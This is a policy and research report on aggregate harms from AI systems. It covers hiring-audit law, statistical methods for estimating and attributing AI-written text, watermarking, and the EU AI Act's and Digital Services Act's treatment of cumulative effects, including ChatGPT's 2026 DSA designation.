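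| Social life | Communication through AI removes cues that help people bond | People read one another's feelings less accurately | Heavy and light users show equal empathy |
| Decisions | Satellite navigation use goes with poorer spatial memory; automation weakens the sense of control | People lose confidence in their own judgement generally | Heavy delegation leaves other decisions unaffected |
| Identity | Social media use correlates with distress about identity | People explore who they are less freely | Personalisation shows no link with a coherent identity |

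The evidence on decisions is the strongest. Much of the rest is correlational, and a lot of it concerns phones and social media, not generative AI. So the evidence in the table is good reason to investigate, but it does not show that low-risk AI systems are causing cumulative harm.

Šucha proposes adding measures of attention, emotional control and independent decision-making to existing surveys, such as the PISA school tests. The first three years would be used to test whether exposure to AI predicts differences between people after accounting for their backgrounds. If it does not, Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would weaken. Such surveys could reveal a decline, but it would be hard to tell from them which systems caused it.

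Another proposal is for developers to map the other AI systems their users already encounter and estimate whether a new one could push people past a critical level. This would be difficult for a single developer, which does not see what people do on its competitors' services. Šucha also suggests simulating populations to avoid waiting decades for results. But a simulation needs assumptions about how strongly AI affects people, which is the main unknown. Šucha acknowledges that the comparison with lead is also limited, because people use technology consciously and can change their habits in response.

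Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, explains that small but real harms might escape oversight because victims don't know about them, regulators don't foresee them, legislators underestimate them and companies have little incentive to fix them. Lu divides the harms into losses of privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and argues that weak accountability and the opacity of algorithms allow them to grow. For instance, a hundred collections of personal data may reveal a great deal about someone even if each reveals little by itself.

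Lu finds that the laws of the United States, the European Union and Japan either overlook some of these harms or ignore their cumulative effects. Lu proposes impact assessments that cover compounded harms, individual rights over algorithmic systems, and rules requiring companies to disclose how they use these systems. However, several of Lu's examples, such as unlawful data collection and facial recognition that flags innocent people as shoplifters, are wrongs in each individual case, and better output audits could catch many of them. Individual rights would also do little about the voting-age lean, since no user would have a reason to complain.

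### Where the law already looks at totals

US employment law has long used the four-fifths rule, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics data. The rule compares selection rates between groups, so no single decision can fail it. Federal agencies generally treat a failure as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the second by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.8, which is just enough to pass.

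The rule is a rough guide, not the legal definition of discrimination. The example shows why the number of applicants matters as well as the ratio. If the software treated two groups of 100 people alike, the numbers advancing would still differ by ten or more about 15% of the time by chance. With 100,000 people in each group, a ratio of 0.9 would pass even though 5,000 fewer women than men advanced, a gap far too large for chance to explain.

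New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires this kind of distribution audit for some hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools must obtain a yearly independent audit, publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as the audit and notices are in order.

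Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for the results. They found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The low number does not prove that employers broke the law, because they have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under it. Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

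The true number could be higher, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits reported how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in the extreme case where all of those applicants belonged to one group and the software had rejected them all. If those applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

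The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and jobs, so a company can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Combining data could also hide gaps in individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data instead. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not measure how the tool treated real people.

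The city did little to check the results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

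Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, plans to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department considers the guidelines unconstitutional. DLA Piper's *US federal* still advises employers to monitor their hiring for adverse impact.

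The EEOC is also giving up a source of aggregate data. Since 1966 it has required large employers to report the race and sex of their workers by job category. The agency argued that it did not need the data to enforce the law and that collecting them was too burdensome (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). Its commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). New York's law takes its race and sex categories from that federal form, so the city may now have to define its own.

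## How can the total be measured and divided among models?

Large employers had to count their workers for the EEOC, but writers rarely report how much of an article or review came from an AI model. Software that judges individual texts makes mistakes. Researchers can still estimate the AI share of a large collection without classifying any single text.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

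The mixture method treats a collection as a blend of human and AI writing, each of which uses a given word at its own rate. If *α* is the share of AI texts, then

observed rate = (1 − *α*) × human rate + *α* × AI rate.

Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 2% of peer reviews by people, in 22% of those by AI, and in 6% of this year's reviews. Solving for *α* gives (6 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 0.2, so a fifth of this year's reviews came from AI. The calculation doesn't show which ones, because people wrote more than a quarter of the reviews that contain the word, and most of the AI reviews don't contain it.

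Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this method to peer reviews for machine-learning conferences, using all non-technical adjectives instead of one word. They took the human rates from reviews written before ChatGPT existed, and the AI rates from reviews a language model wrote when given the papers and the reviewers' instructions. When they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, their estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best detector of single texts was off by up to 11.2 points.

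AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 10.6% of the sentences in one conference's reviews and 16.9% in another's. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no clear increase in AI use. Having ChatGPT correct only spelling and grammar barely raised the estimate, so the method mostly measures heavier use.

An accurate estimate depends on guessing correctly how people use AI. If reviewers' prompts led the model to write "intricate" in only 12% of reviews, the same observed 6% would mean *α* was 40%. Two teams that applied the approach to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%.

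The human rate can be wrong too. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, when essentially none of the text was AI-written. With one standard for all countries and fields, the method estimated 4.4% AI text on average, with 17% in economics and management, about 9% for the United States and close to zero for Russia. Using separate standards for each country and field shrank these differences by about two thirds, but the average stayed at 4–5%. A regulator who used a single standard would therefore mistake some groups' usual writing style for AI use.

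### Excess words

In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) avoided guessing the AI rate by borrowing a method from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 14.4 million biomedical abstracts, they projected each word's 2021–22 trend to 2024 and measured how far its actual frequency exceeded the projection.

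"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts had passed through an AI model. Counting abstracts with any of 222 rarer marker words raised this minimum to 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0%. New research topics don't explain the excess, because almost all the words that surged in 2024 were stylistic, whereas those that surged during the pandemic were mostly about its subject matter, such as "respiratory".

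These figures are minimums because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the marker words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) came closer to the true share in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. AI could have added it only to the 67% that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67, or 25%, must have involved AI. They then looked for a group of words broad enough that nearly every AI-edited text would contain at least one. Such a group brings the minimum close to the true share, within two percentage points in simulations.

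By this measure, 89% of open-access biomedical papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. A text counts if AI helped with any part of it, so longer texts are more likely to count. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI assistance. These percentages don't measure how much of the text AI wrote.

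The method also assumes that human writing would have continued on its 2018–2022 trend. But people may pick up AI vocabulary from what they read. Yakura and colleagues (cited by Kosch and colleagues) found AI-typical words spreading in unscripted academic speech on podcasts. If people in the earlier example had started using "intricate" in 3% of their own reviews, the true AI share would be 16%, not 20%. Writers who delete such words lower the estimate, as do newer models that use them less. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller than the direct effect of AI editing. In support of this view, more than 70% of researchers in a publisher's survey said in mid-2025 that they used AI for writing assistance.

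### How much AI text is there?

Estimates for other kinds of scientific writing are also high. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) adapted Holzwarth and colleagues' method and estimated AI involvement in 41.9% of Korean-language abstracts in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026. The 2026 estimate rose to 77–97% when the study assumed that AI had drafted the abstracts in a particular way. The study also found that light polishing alone could not have produced the new vocabulary, a finding that depends less on the exact percentage.

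For news, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a commercial detector on 186,000 articles published between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 4% of articles disclosed AI use.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on 5.1 million web pages in many languages. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

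*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same detectors and found signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Much of the gap is probably because the study counted flagged pages without adjusting for the detector's errors. The mixture formula, with shares of flagged pages in place of word rates, shows how much this can matter. A detector that flags 1% of human pages and 40% of AI pages would flag 10% of all pages if the true AI share were (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or 23%. The 40% is invented, but Visokay and colleagues estimated real error rates from labelled texts and from pages collected before ChatGPT.

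The share of web pages with signs of AI also depends on their age, because many are older than ChatGPT. In an analysis published by the Pew Research Center, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10–15% of the pages had a publication date, and these may not be typical.

A share of pages is also a poor guide to what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central sites. If readers spend most of their time on central sites, AI text makes up less than 24% of what they read.

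### Measuring exposure and its effects

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI the way environmental health researchers study air pollution. It distinguishes personal exposure, which comes from using AI deliberately, from ambient exposure, which reaches people through news feeds, insurers and hospitals whether or not they choose to use AI. For example, a patient who has never opened a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked their case as less urgent.

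The two kinds overlap. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. They chose to search, but many may not have chosen to consult an AI model.

One person's use of AI can change another's exposure to it. Social media feeds respond to what many users do, so a person's exchanges with an AI system can alter what their friends see. A doctor's diagnostic software affects patients who don't use AI. These effects violate a standard assumption of medical research, that treating one person doesn't change anyone else's results. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two teenagers who both use one daily may have quite different exposures.

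Comparing users with non-users can understate the harm, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 6% of pupils become depressed in schools where nobody uses chatbots. In otherwise similar schools where half the pupils use them, 9% of users and 8% of non-users become depressed. Comparing pupils within the second group of schools suggests an effect of one percentage point, but the rate is three points higher among users and two points higher among non-users than in the schools without chatbots. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that separate such direct and indirect effects. But they point out that a single model update can change exposure for millions of people everywhere, which may leave no unaffected schools to compare.

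Under one proposal, health surveys would record which AI tools people have access to, which they use, how heavily, for what purposes and how much they depend on them. Researchers would also record the laws, platform rules and model versions that shape this use. In a representative survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Overall, 17% of adults used it for health-related purposes. The share was higher among Black adults (30%) than among white (16%) or Hispanic adults (9%), though these subgroups were small.

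Such differences are one reason not to rely solely on developers' records, which cover only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on those records alone to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Surveys include non-users, but the team knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health.

Their worked example is a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. The outcome would be a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for teenagers. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, and allow chatbot use to vary over time.

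Teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which would make the chatbots look harmful in the study even if they helped. Chatbot use may also replace sleep or time with friends, and the chatbot may change during the year. App logs would measure use more accurately than teenagers' memories but would not solve these problems. Researchers also should not assume that more use always means more harm, because moderate use may help some teenagers while heavy use hurts them. The average effect across all users could then be close to zero.

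### How air scientists divide a total

Even a well-measured effect would not show whose AI had caused it. Air scientists have a similar problem with smog, and they often use chemical fingerprints to divide it among its sources. Watson, Chow and Fujita (2004), in *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC*, describe the method, called chemical mass balance, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each type of source emits chemicals in characteristic proportions. If source *j* contributes *S*ⱼ micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, and chemical *i* makes up a fraction *F*ᵢⱼ of those particles, the total concentration of that chemical is

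*C*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ₁*S*₁ + *F*ᵢ₂*S*₂ + …

If scientists measure enough chemicals, they can calculate how much each source contributes. Suppose potassium makes up 4% of wood smoke and none of diesel exhaust, while soot makes up 10% of wood smoke and 60% of diesel exhaust. If a cubic metre of air contains 0.4 micrograms of potassium, it must contain 10 micrograms of wood smoke, including 1 microgram of soot. If the air contains 7 micrograms of soot in total, the other 6 must come from 10 micrograms of diesel exhaust.

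An early version of the method showed, without an inspection of every chimney, that home wood burning was a major source of particles in Portland, Oregon, and it helped officials write the plan to control them. But EPA's *Air Pollutant Receptor Modeling* explains that the method assigns pollution to types of source, not to individual emitters. With the usual particle measurements, it can separate only about five to seven types.

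Similar sources are hard to tell apart. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could separate diesel from petrol exhaust where vehicles were the main source of carbon. When smoke from burning vegetation was also present, they could estimate only a combined figure for motor vehicles. If a source is left out of the equations, the method can wrongly assign its pollution to sources that resemble it. A source is easier to identify if it has a single telltale chemical, but a review for the California Air Resources Board found such tracers for only a few categories, including wood burning, meat cooking and tobacco smoke.

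### Models have recognisable styles

Software can also often identify which AI model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguished between several chat models with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for a group of base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Model families are easier to identify than individual models. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple classifier identified the right family 80.4% of the time but the exact model only 49.6%.

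A regulator would also face new models and unfamiliar topics. When *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) changed both the topic and the model version between training and testing, its best method still identified the correct model family 74.3% of the time.

Rewriting a passage obscures which model wrote it more than translating it does. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) trained a classifier that identified, with 98.7% accuracy, which of seven models had written a passage. Translating the passages into another language and back reduced accuracy to 96.7%. Paraphrasing reduced it to 53.1%, and rewriting in a different style reduced it to 29.0%, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The rewritten passages could still be distinguished from the human texts in the experiment. Rewriting may therefore leave the total measurable while removing the evidence needed to divide it among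 models.

The best current models may be harder to fool about which model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that they could identify the specific model without special training, and that AI paraphrasing only partly hid authorship. But they could also identify who wrote about half of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, so a regulator who used them to trace AI text could expose people who had good reasons to write anonymously.

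Software can estimate each developer's share of a collection without attributing every text correctly. Suppose it credits developer A with 80% of A's texts and, wrongly, with 20% of B's. If it credits A with 44% of a collection of their texts, the mixture formula gives A's true share as (44 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 40%.

Now suppose users paraphrase everything, and the software then credits A with 55% of A's texts and 45% of B's. It would credit A with 49% of the collection. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would put A's share at 48%. The new rates would give the correct 40%, but each percentage point of error in the 49% would shift the answer by ten points. Paraphrasing therefore makes the two developers' shares hard to separate, just as wood smoke obscured the difference between diesel and petrol.

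Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so some text may come from models that the software has not been trained to recognize. Some developers also train their models on another model's outputs. This can pass on that model's style, so a fingerprint may point to the original model's developer instead of the firm whose model wrote the text.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a fingerprint that the developer adds on purpose. Liang and colleagues describe a method in which software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each word, then makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the developer's secret key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. If each developer has its own key, the count also shows which developer's model produced the text.

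If the green list always contains half the vocabulary, about 100 words in a 200-word human text will be green. The chance of a human text reaching 140 by luck is roughly one in 100 million. If someone paraphrases a watermarked text and its count falls to 120, about one human text in 350 would reach that count by chance. That would be weak evidence in a search through a million human texts, since nearly 3,000 would match by accident. Longer texts can provide stronger evidence, because 480 green words out of 800 are about as unlikely as 140 out of 200.

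Another method looks for traces of a model's internal activity in its text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), this method became less accurate when the researchers used AI to paraphrase the human texts as well as the AI texts, because the paraphrased human writing could be mistaken for AI writing. The watermark results hardly changed. However, watermarks need the developer's cooperation, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

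A provenance record is a digitally signed note attached to a file that identifies the program that made it. While the note stays attached, it can identify the source without any statistics, and the signature reveals tampering. But the note is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email or takes a screenshot of an image, so content without a record could have come from anywhere. Labelling laws may make watermarks and records more common, but even a perfect mark shows only that a model was involved, not how much the user changed or whether anyone read the result.

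### Usage statistics

Developers know how many answers their services produce, so their usage statistics are the most direct way to compare firms. Later paraphrasing or editing doesn't change these counts. But developers usually can't see whether a user published an answer or deleted it, and developers of open-weight models can't count what people generate on their own machines.

A regulator also has to weight each model's output count by what the outputs do. Suppose developer A's assistant gives 60 million answers about the voting age, favouring yes in 51% of them and no in the rest, while B's gives 40 million and favours yes in 53%. The surplus of yes over no answers is 1.2 million for A and 2.4 million for B, so B produced two thirds of the total surplus with fewer answers. To calculate these shares, a regulator would need a distribution audit of each model as well as the counts.

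Some totals have no natural division even with perfect data. Suppose the planning office that can read 100 objections a day would receive 80 without AI, and the users of each of two assistants add nine more. The average delay rises from 0.05 working days to 0.5. Removing either assistant would leave 89 objections and a delay of 0.09 days, a reduction of about 0.41 days. The reductions for the two assistants add up to 0.82 days, although the total increase is only 0.45. Officials could split the increase equally or by number of objections, but they would have to decide which is fairer, and measurement can't settle that.

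### Outages, bans and new versions

A sudden change in access to one model can show how much that model contributes. Suppose an assistant goes offline for a week. Objections at planning offices fall from 99 to 92 a day in areas where most people use it, and from 99 to 97 where most people use a competitor. If something that affected both areas, such as a holiday, caused the drop of two, the assistant accounts for the other five objections a day.

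Researchers call this a natural experiment because events, not researchers, decide who gets the treatment. It works even when people paraphrase or edit AI text, since it measures the effect without identifying any text. But if half the affected users switch to a competitor or an open-weight model, the outage shows what would happen if one assistant disappeared and understates their reliance on AI as a whole. A week is also too short to reveal slow effects such as convergence.

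Bans last longer, but governments may impose them when public opinion or behaviour is already changing. New versions can be informative if developers release them in stages, because some people still have the old one. Parikh and colleagues also suggest using changes to safety filters and new AI laws. When a change reaches everyone at once, as ChatGPT's release did in most countries, researchers have to build a comparison from something the change did not affect. The podcast study linked the spread of AI-typical words to ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases that had previously followed the same trend.

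### From measurement to regulation

Measuring trends requires the least precision. If the mixture method always finds 4% AI text where there is none, it can still show fairly well how fast the share is growing. Word frequencies and corrected detectors are therefore good enough to show regulators where AI text is spreading, as long as researchers keep updating the word lists and checking them against surveys. Measuring a trend in harm would also require repeated population studies like the one Parikh and colleagues propose.

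Usage statistics are probably the best starting point for estimating each model's share of the total, provided that all large developers count usage in the same way. Style fingerprints could serve as a rough check, and researchers could use outages to test whether a firm's share of outputs matches its share of effects. These estimates may be accurate enough for a charge, or for market-share liability, in which each firm pays according to its sales. But developers hold most of the data, so outsiders could calculate the shares only if companies volunteered the figures or the law gave researchers access.

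Proving that texts came from one firm is harder, even with accurate software. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of a developer's texts and wrongly attributes 1% of all other texts to it. If the developer wrote 1% of a collection, half the texts attributed to it would be somebody else's. An intact watermark, a signed record, or server logs containing the same text would be much stronger evidence. Testing many texts together can also help. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether most samples in a set came from one model, though its experiments used computer code rather than ordinary prose.

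A regulator needs this kind of attribution only to connect a firm to texts already in circulation. To prove that the voting-age assistant leans towards yes, an auditor can ask the developer's model directly.

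## What do current laws require about effects that build up across many outputs?

An auditor could ask a model the voting-age question 19,600 times, but few laws give anyone a reason to. Two EU laws come closest. The AI Act sets rules for AI models and products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to examine their effects on society, and in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services that must do this. Only some US and Chinese rules address aggregate harm.

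### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Recital 29 of the AI Act explains the Act's ban on manipulative AI. It covers systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, "including harms that may be accumulated over time". The developer need not intend the harm. A companion chatbot that gradually talked a lonely user into giving up their friends might therefore break the law even if no single message did much damage.

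A recital guides how courts read a law but creates no duty by itself. The ban is in Article 5, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains when it applies. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability such as age or poverty, and it must distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. The voting-age assistant uses no such technique, since its answers are accurate and present both sides. A court would also struggle to identify a person or group that a one-point lean had significantly harmed. The ban is much better suited to harm that accumulates in one person's life than to harm spread across a population.

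Elsewhere, the act classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence how people vote, including in referendums. This would cover a campaign's persuasion bot but not a general assistant that unintentionally favours one side. Hiring software is also high-risk, but the act regulates each system separately, so nobody has to check whether ten employers' systems reject the same people. The duties for both uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

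### Systemic risk and the largest models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, based on its definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

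The act's references to reach and effects on society fit aggregate harm well, but it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, cheap model can favor one side 51 to 49 or write a thousand polite planning objections, so a developer could argue that neither risk is specific to advanced models. A regulator might reply that the best models are more persuasive and have more users, but no court has settled the point.

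If a risk qualifies, Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate it, whether it stems from the model's development, release or use. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. The act defines serious incidents by results such as death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so a developer would have no incident to report for a half-point lean.

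The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Training computation is a poor guide to aggregate harm because it doesn't measure how many people use the model. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the number of users is one of its criteria.

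The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. The word "strategic" again fits a propaganda campaign better than an unintended result of training.

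Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter mentions risks to democratic processes and public mental health as ones to consider. It treats dependence on a model's reach and compounding effects as signs that a risk is systemic. A developer that took this seriously could audit the distribution of its model's political answers before each release. But the developer first decides which additional risks are worth assessing. Each developer also assesses only its own models, so none would be responsible for the similarity that Kim and colleagues found between five companies' models.

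Since 27 July 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has had stronger powers to check such judgements. The July amendment lets it request information, run its own evaluations, order remedies and impose fines, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The AI Office could therefore run its own test by asking a model the voting-age question. Finding that the model favours one side would not prove a breach, because the act sets no limit on how far a model may lean.

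### Labels

The act's labelling duty covers many more developers. Article 50(2) requires AI-generated audio, images, video and text to carry a machine-readable mark. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December. Separately, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

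Marks could make it easier to measure how much AI text is in circulation, but the act does not limit the amount. Everyone in a town could still send the planning office a correctly marked AI-written objection. The marking duty also exempts tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. Text that an AI has lightly checked for grammar can therefore go unmarked, although Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked only to fix grammar pushed essays in a common direction. An edit that changed an essay's meaning should not be exempt, but someone would have to compare the two versions to detect the change.

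### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 then requires the company to assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. The company must do this at least once a year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

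The act lists four groups of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights, including media pluralism; civic discourse, elections and public security; and public health, children, gender-based violence and people's wellbeing. Only the first depends on content being unlawful. A slant across millions of accurate answers during a referendum campaign has a foreseeable effect on civic discourse and voting, so the voting-age lean fits this duty better than anything in the AI Act.

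Companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of global annual revenue. But the DSA does not specify how to measure each risk. A company could audit only its outputs, by counting the posts it removed, and never examine the overall pattern. Two European civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, found that the first risk reports contained very little data on whether companies' measures worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for consistent and reliable metrics.

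Outside researchers can fill some of this gap. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Others have a right to data that is already public on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites, which can't be determined from any single summary.

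For a chatbot, vetted access matters more than public access because most conversations are private. Researchers could use it to find out how often users raise a political topic and how the answers lean, which are the two quantities needed to compare how much each developer contributes to a total effect.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September. The average a year earlier was 120.4 million.

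The designation gives OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is not a finding that OpenAI broke any rule. The duties include assessing ChatGPT's effects on elections, fundamental rights and users' mental wellbeing. OpenAI had recently announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that it will have to include the advertising system in its assessment and keep a public archive of the ads.

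There is disagreement over how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer prompts. But ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

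Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment could include ChatGPT's conversations, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. They also mention a precedent against this reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They argue that even if the chat function is excluded, the assessment must address how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

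Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had gone further, arguing in *Between search and platform* that a model answering from memory serves the same purpose as a search engine, since both respond to open-ended questions with information drawn from much of the web. They also wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it for others. Stan warns that the platform label could suggest that the model's answers are somebody else's content, because platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users upload.

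The difference could determine whether anyone finds a lean. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, and the software determines when to search. If its searched answers to the voting-age question were evenly balanced and 52% of the others favoured yes, about 51% of all answers would favour yes, but an assessment limited to search would find no lean.

Lorente and Gardhouse also think ChatGPT could, over time, weaken people's habit of weighing evidence, because it gives one coherent answer whereas a traditional search engine offers several sources to compare. That would be an aggregate harm, and it fits the DSA's category of civic discourse. They do not measure this risk, so OpenAI would need something like a population study to assess it properly.

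The public may have to wait until 2028 to learn what OpenAI assessed. The DSA lets a company withhold its risk report until three months after it receives the related audit, and the first audit can take a year. The Commission designated the first companies in April 2023, and they published their initial assessments in November 2024.

Even a broad reading of the designation would leave gaps. Ten assistants with 40 million EU users each could together reach most of the population, and none would have to assess anything under Article 34. Where several services do exceed the threshold, each assessment must be "specific to their services", so convergence between them could still go unexamined. Congestion, such as a slow planning office, also does not clearly belong to any of the four groups of risk.

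### Smuha's borrowings from environmental law

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) criticised the AI Act, then still a proposal, for neglecting harm to society. Individual harm sets back one person's interests, as when a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against them. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats people equally, and it affects even people the system never scans. Smuha notes that societal harm usually comes from widespread or repeated use, so it often overlaps with aggregate harm.

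Most legal remedies depend on an injured person going to court, and Smuha gives three reasons why this fails. People may not know that anything happened to them, their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or they may have accepted the practice in return for something they wanted. All three apply to the voting-age assistant, whose users cannot see its lean, each lose almost nothing, and get a useful answer.

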